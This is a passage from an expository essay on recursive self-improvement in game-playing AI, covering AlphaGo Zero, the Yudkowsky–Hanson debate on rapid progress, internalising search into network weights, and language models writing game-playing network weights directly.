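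*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes two processes that are both called recursive self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, while open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. AlphaGo Zero clearly belongs to the first kind, because its network and the search it guides change, but the objective and the learning algorithm stay as people wrote them.

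People improved the system between the two AlphaGo Zero runs, but the program could not improve its own network design during a run, even though the design accounted for much of its strength.

The pace of learning supports the same conclusion. In Jones's experiments with Hex, each further 500 Elo points took ten times as much computation as the last 500. The feedback kept progress going, but strength did not rise faster and faster for the same amount of computation, as it should have if each gain made the next one easier.

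AlphaGo Zero became evidence in a debate about rapid self-improvement. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 over whether a single AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to depend much less on any one system's basic design than on accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts from many companies. In October 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side, because it used none of the centuries of human Go knowledge and had a simpler design than its predecessors, yet was stronger. He did not describe this as recursive self-improvement, and thought it more striking that abilities could grow so quickly without any.

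Hanson replied that computer science has always produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list. AlphaGo Zero added a valuable one. But most practical problems still need complicated combinations of tools, and Hanson saw no reason to treat one more tool as much evidence that general AI would be different.

Yudkowsky's reading fits Go well, where human knowledge of the game turned out to be unnecessary. It is a much weaker guide to other tasks, because in Go the program had exact rules and unlimited games. AlphaStar also had unlimited games, but in DeepMind's shorter runs it still played very badly without human data. The disagreement depends largely on whether most valuable tasks are more like Go or more like StarCraft, which the seven cases don't settle.

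### Absorbing a slow search into a fast network

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give a formal account of the step that turns computation into weights. Let h_θ be the function that a network with weights θ computes. Let P be a slower procedure that can call the network many times but can't change its weights. New weights θ′ *internalise* the procedure if

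h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x) for every input x

and the network with the new weights gives its answer in less time than the procedure takes. They name Samuel's checkers program and AlphaGo Zero as examples.

In AlphaGo Zero, P is the search. Ideally, the new network would produce in one evaluation the move probabilities that the old one needed 1,600 simulations to reach. The next search would then start from the new network and improve on it again. AlphaGo Zero never came close to this ideal, since its final network was still far weaker without search. The definition also doesn't require P to be good. A network can learn to reproduce a bad search as accurately as a good one, so the process needs the rules of the game to correct the search.

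A network can learn a task that is otherwise too hard to learn if it first learns a slow procedure for it. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for parity, the calculation that the Nim networks failed to learn. Their simplified transformer has to find the parity of certain input bits without being told which bits count, which is computationally hard to learn from the answers alone. It first trains on examples that include every intermediate step, and then on examples with the steps removed one at a time, until it gives the answer directly. But its training data contained the correct steps, whereas a Nim player would have to find useful steps through its own search, and on seven heaps it found none.

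Internalising steps can also make a network less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In another experiment, transformers learned to keep a running total that wraps round like a clock, over as many as 25 steps. The more steps they internalised, the more mistakes they tended to make on inputs drawn from a different distribution from the training data. Networks with wide layers did better than equally large networks with more layers, which suggests that the networks were not replaying the steps one after another and may instead have learned shortcuts that work on familiar inputs. KataGo's network has a similar weakness when it plays without search. It loses to crude tricks that a short search would expose, but nobody has tested whether the cause is the same.

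### Weights written without any training games

A network can also acquire some skill at a game without playing it. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) gave a language model the rules of a game and one worked example from a different game. The model had to write every weight of a network that would play the new game, without any training. It did this for ten games, from Nim to chess endgames.

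Six of the ten networks were correct in every reachable position, of which there were as many as 104,399. They succeeded where a single pass through the network can check that a move is right. Nim is the clearest case because a formula, the nim-sum, gives the answer. An AlphaZero-style program learned nothing useful about seven-heap Nim from its games, while the written network needed no games. But the language model had trained on human writing, which presumably included the theory of Nim published in 1901. The written network therefore drew on far more human knowledge than AlphaGo Zero did, although it contained no experience of the game.

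Most of the correct networks also had to store the right moves for a list of exceptions, positions where the general rules gave the wrong move. The list covered about 7 in every 1,000 positions on a reduced Connect Four board and 890 in every 1,000 in Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim.

The method failed where good play requires a plan. In two chess endgames, the written networks found checkmate in one move 84.9 and 100 per cent of the time. When they had to play the whole ending against an opponent, they succeeded only 0.57 and 9.13 per cent of the time. The only networks that played these endings perfectly stored a separate entry for every position. Six further attempts, with language models from three companies, had the same limitation.

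Garrido Merchán then gave an opponent the same written judgement of positions and let it look two moves ahead, one by each side. The opponent beat the written network in every game. Takehi and colleagues, who introduced the technique, found something similar on a 9×9 Go board, according to Garrido Merchán. Their written network won more than half its games against two smaller trained networks without looking ahead, but needed up to 50 extra evaluations during play to beat a trained network of its own size.
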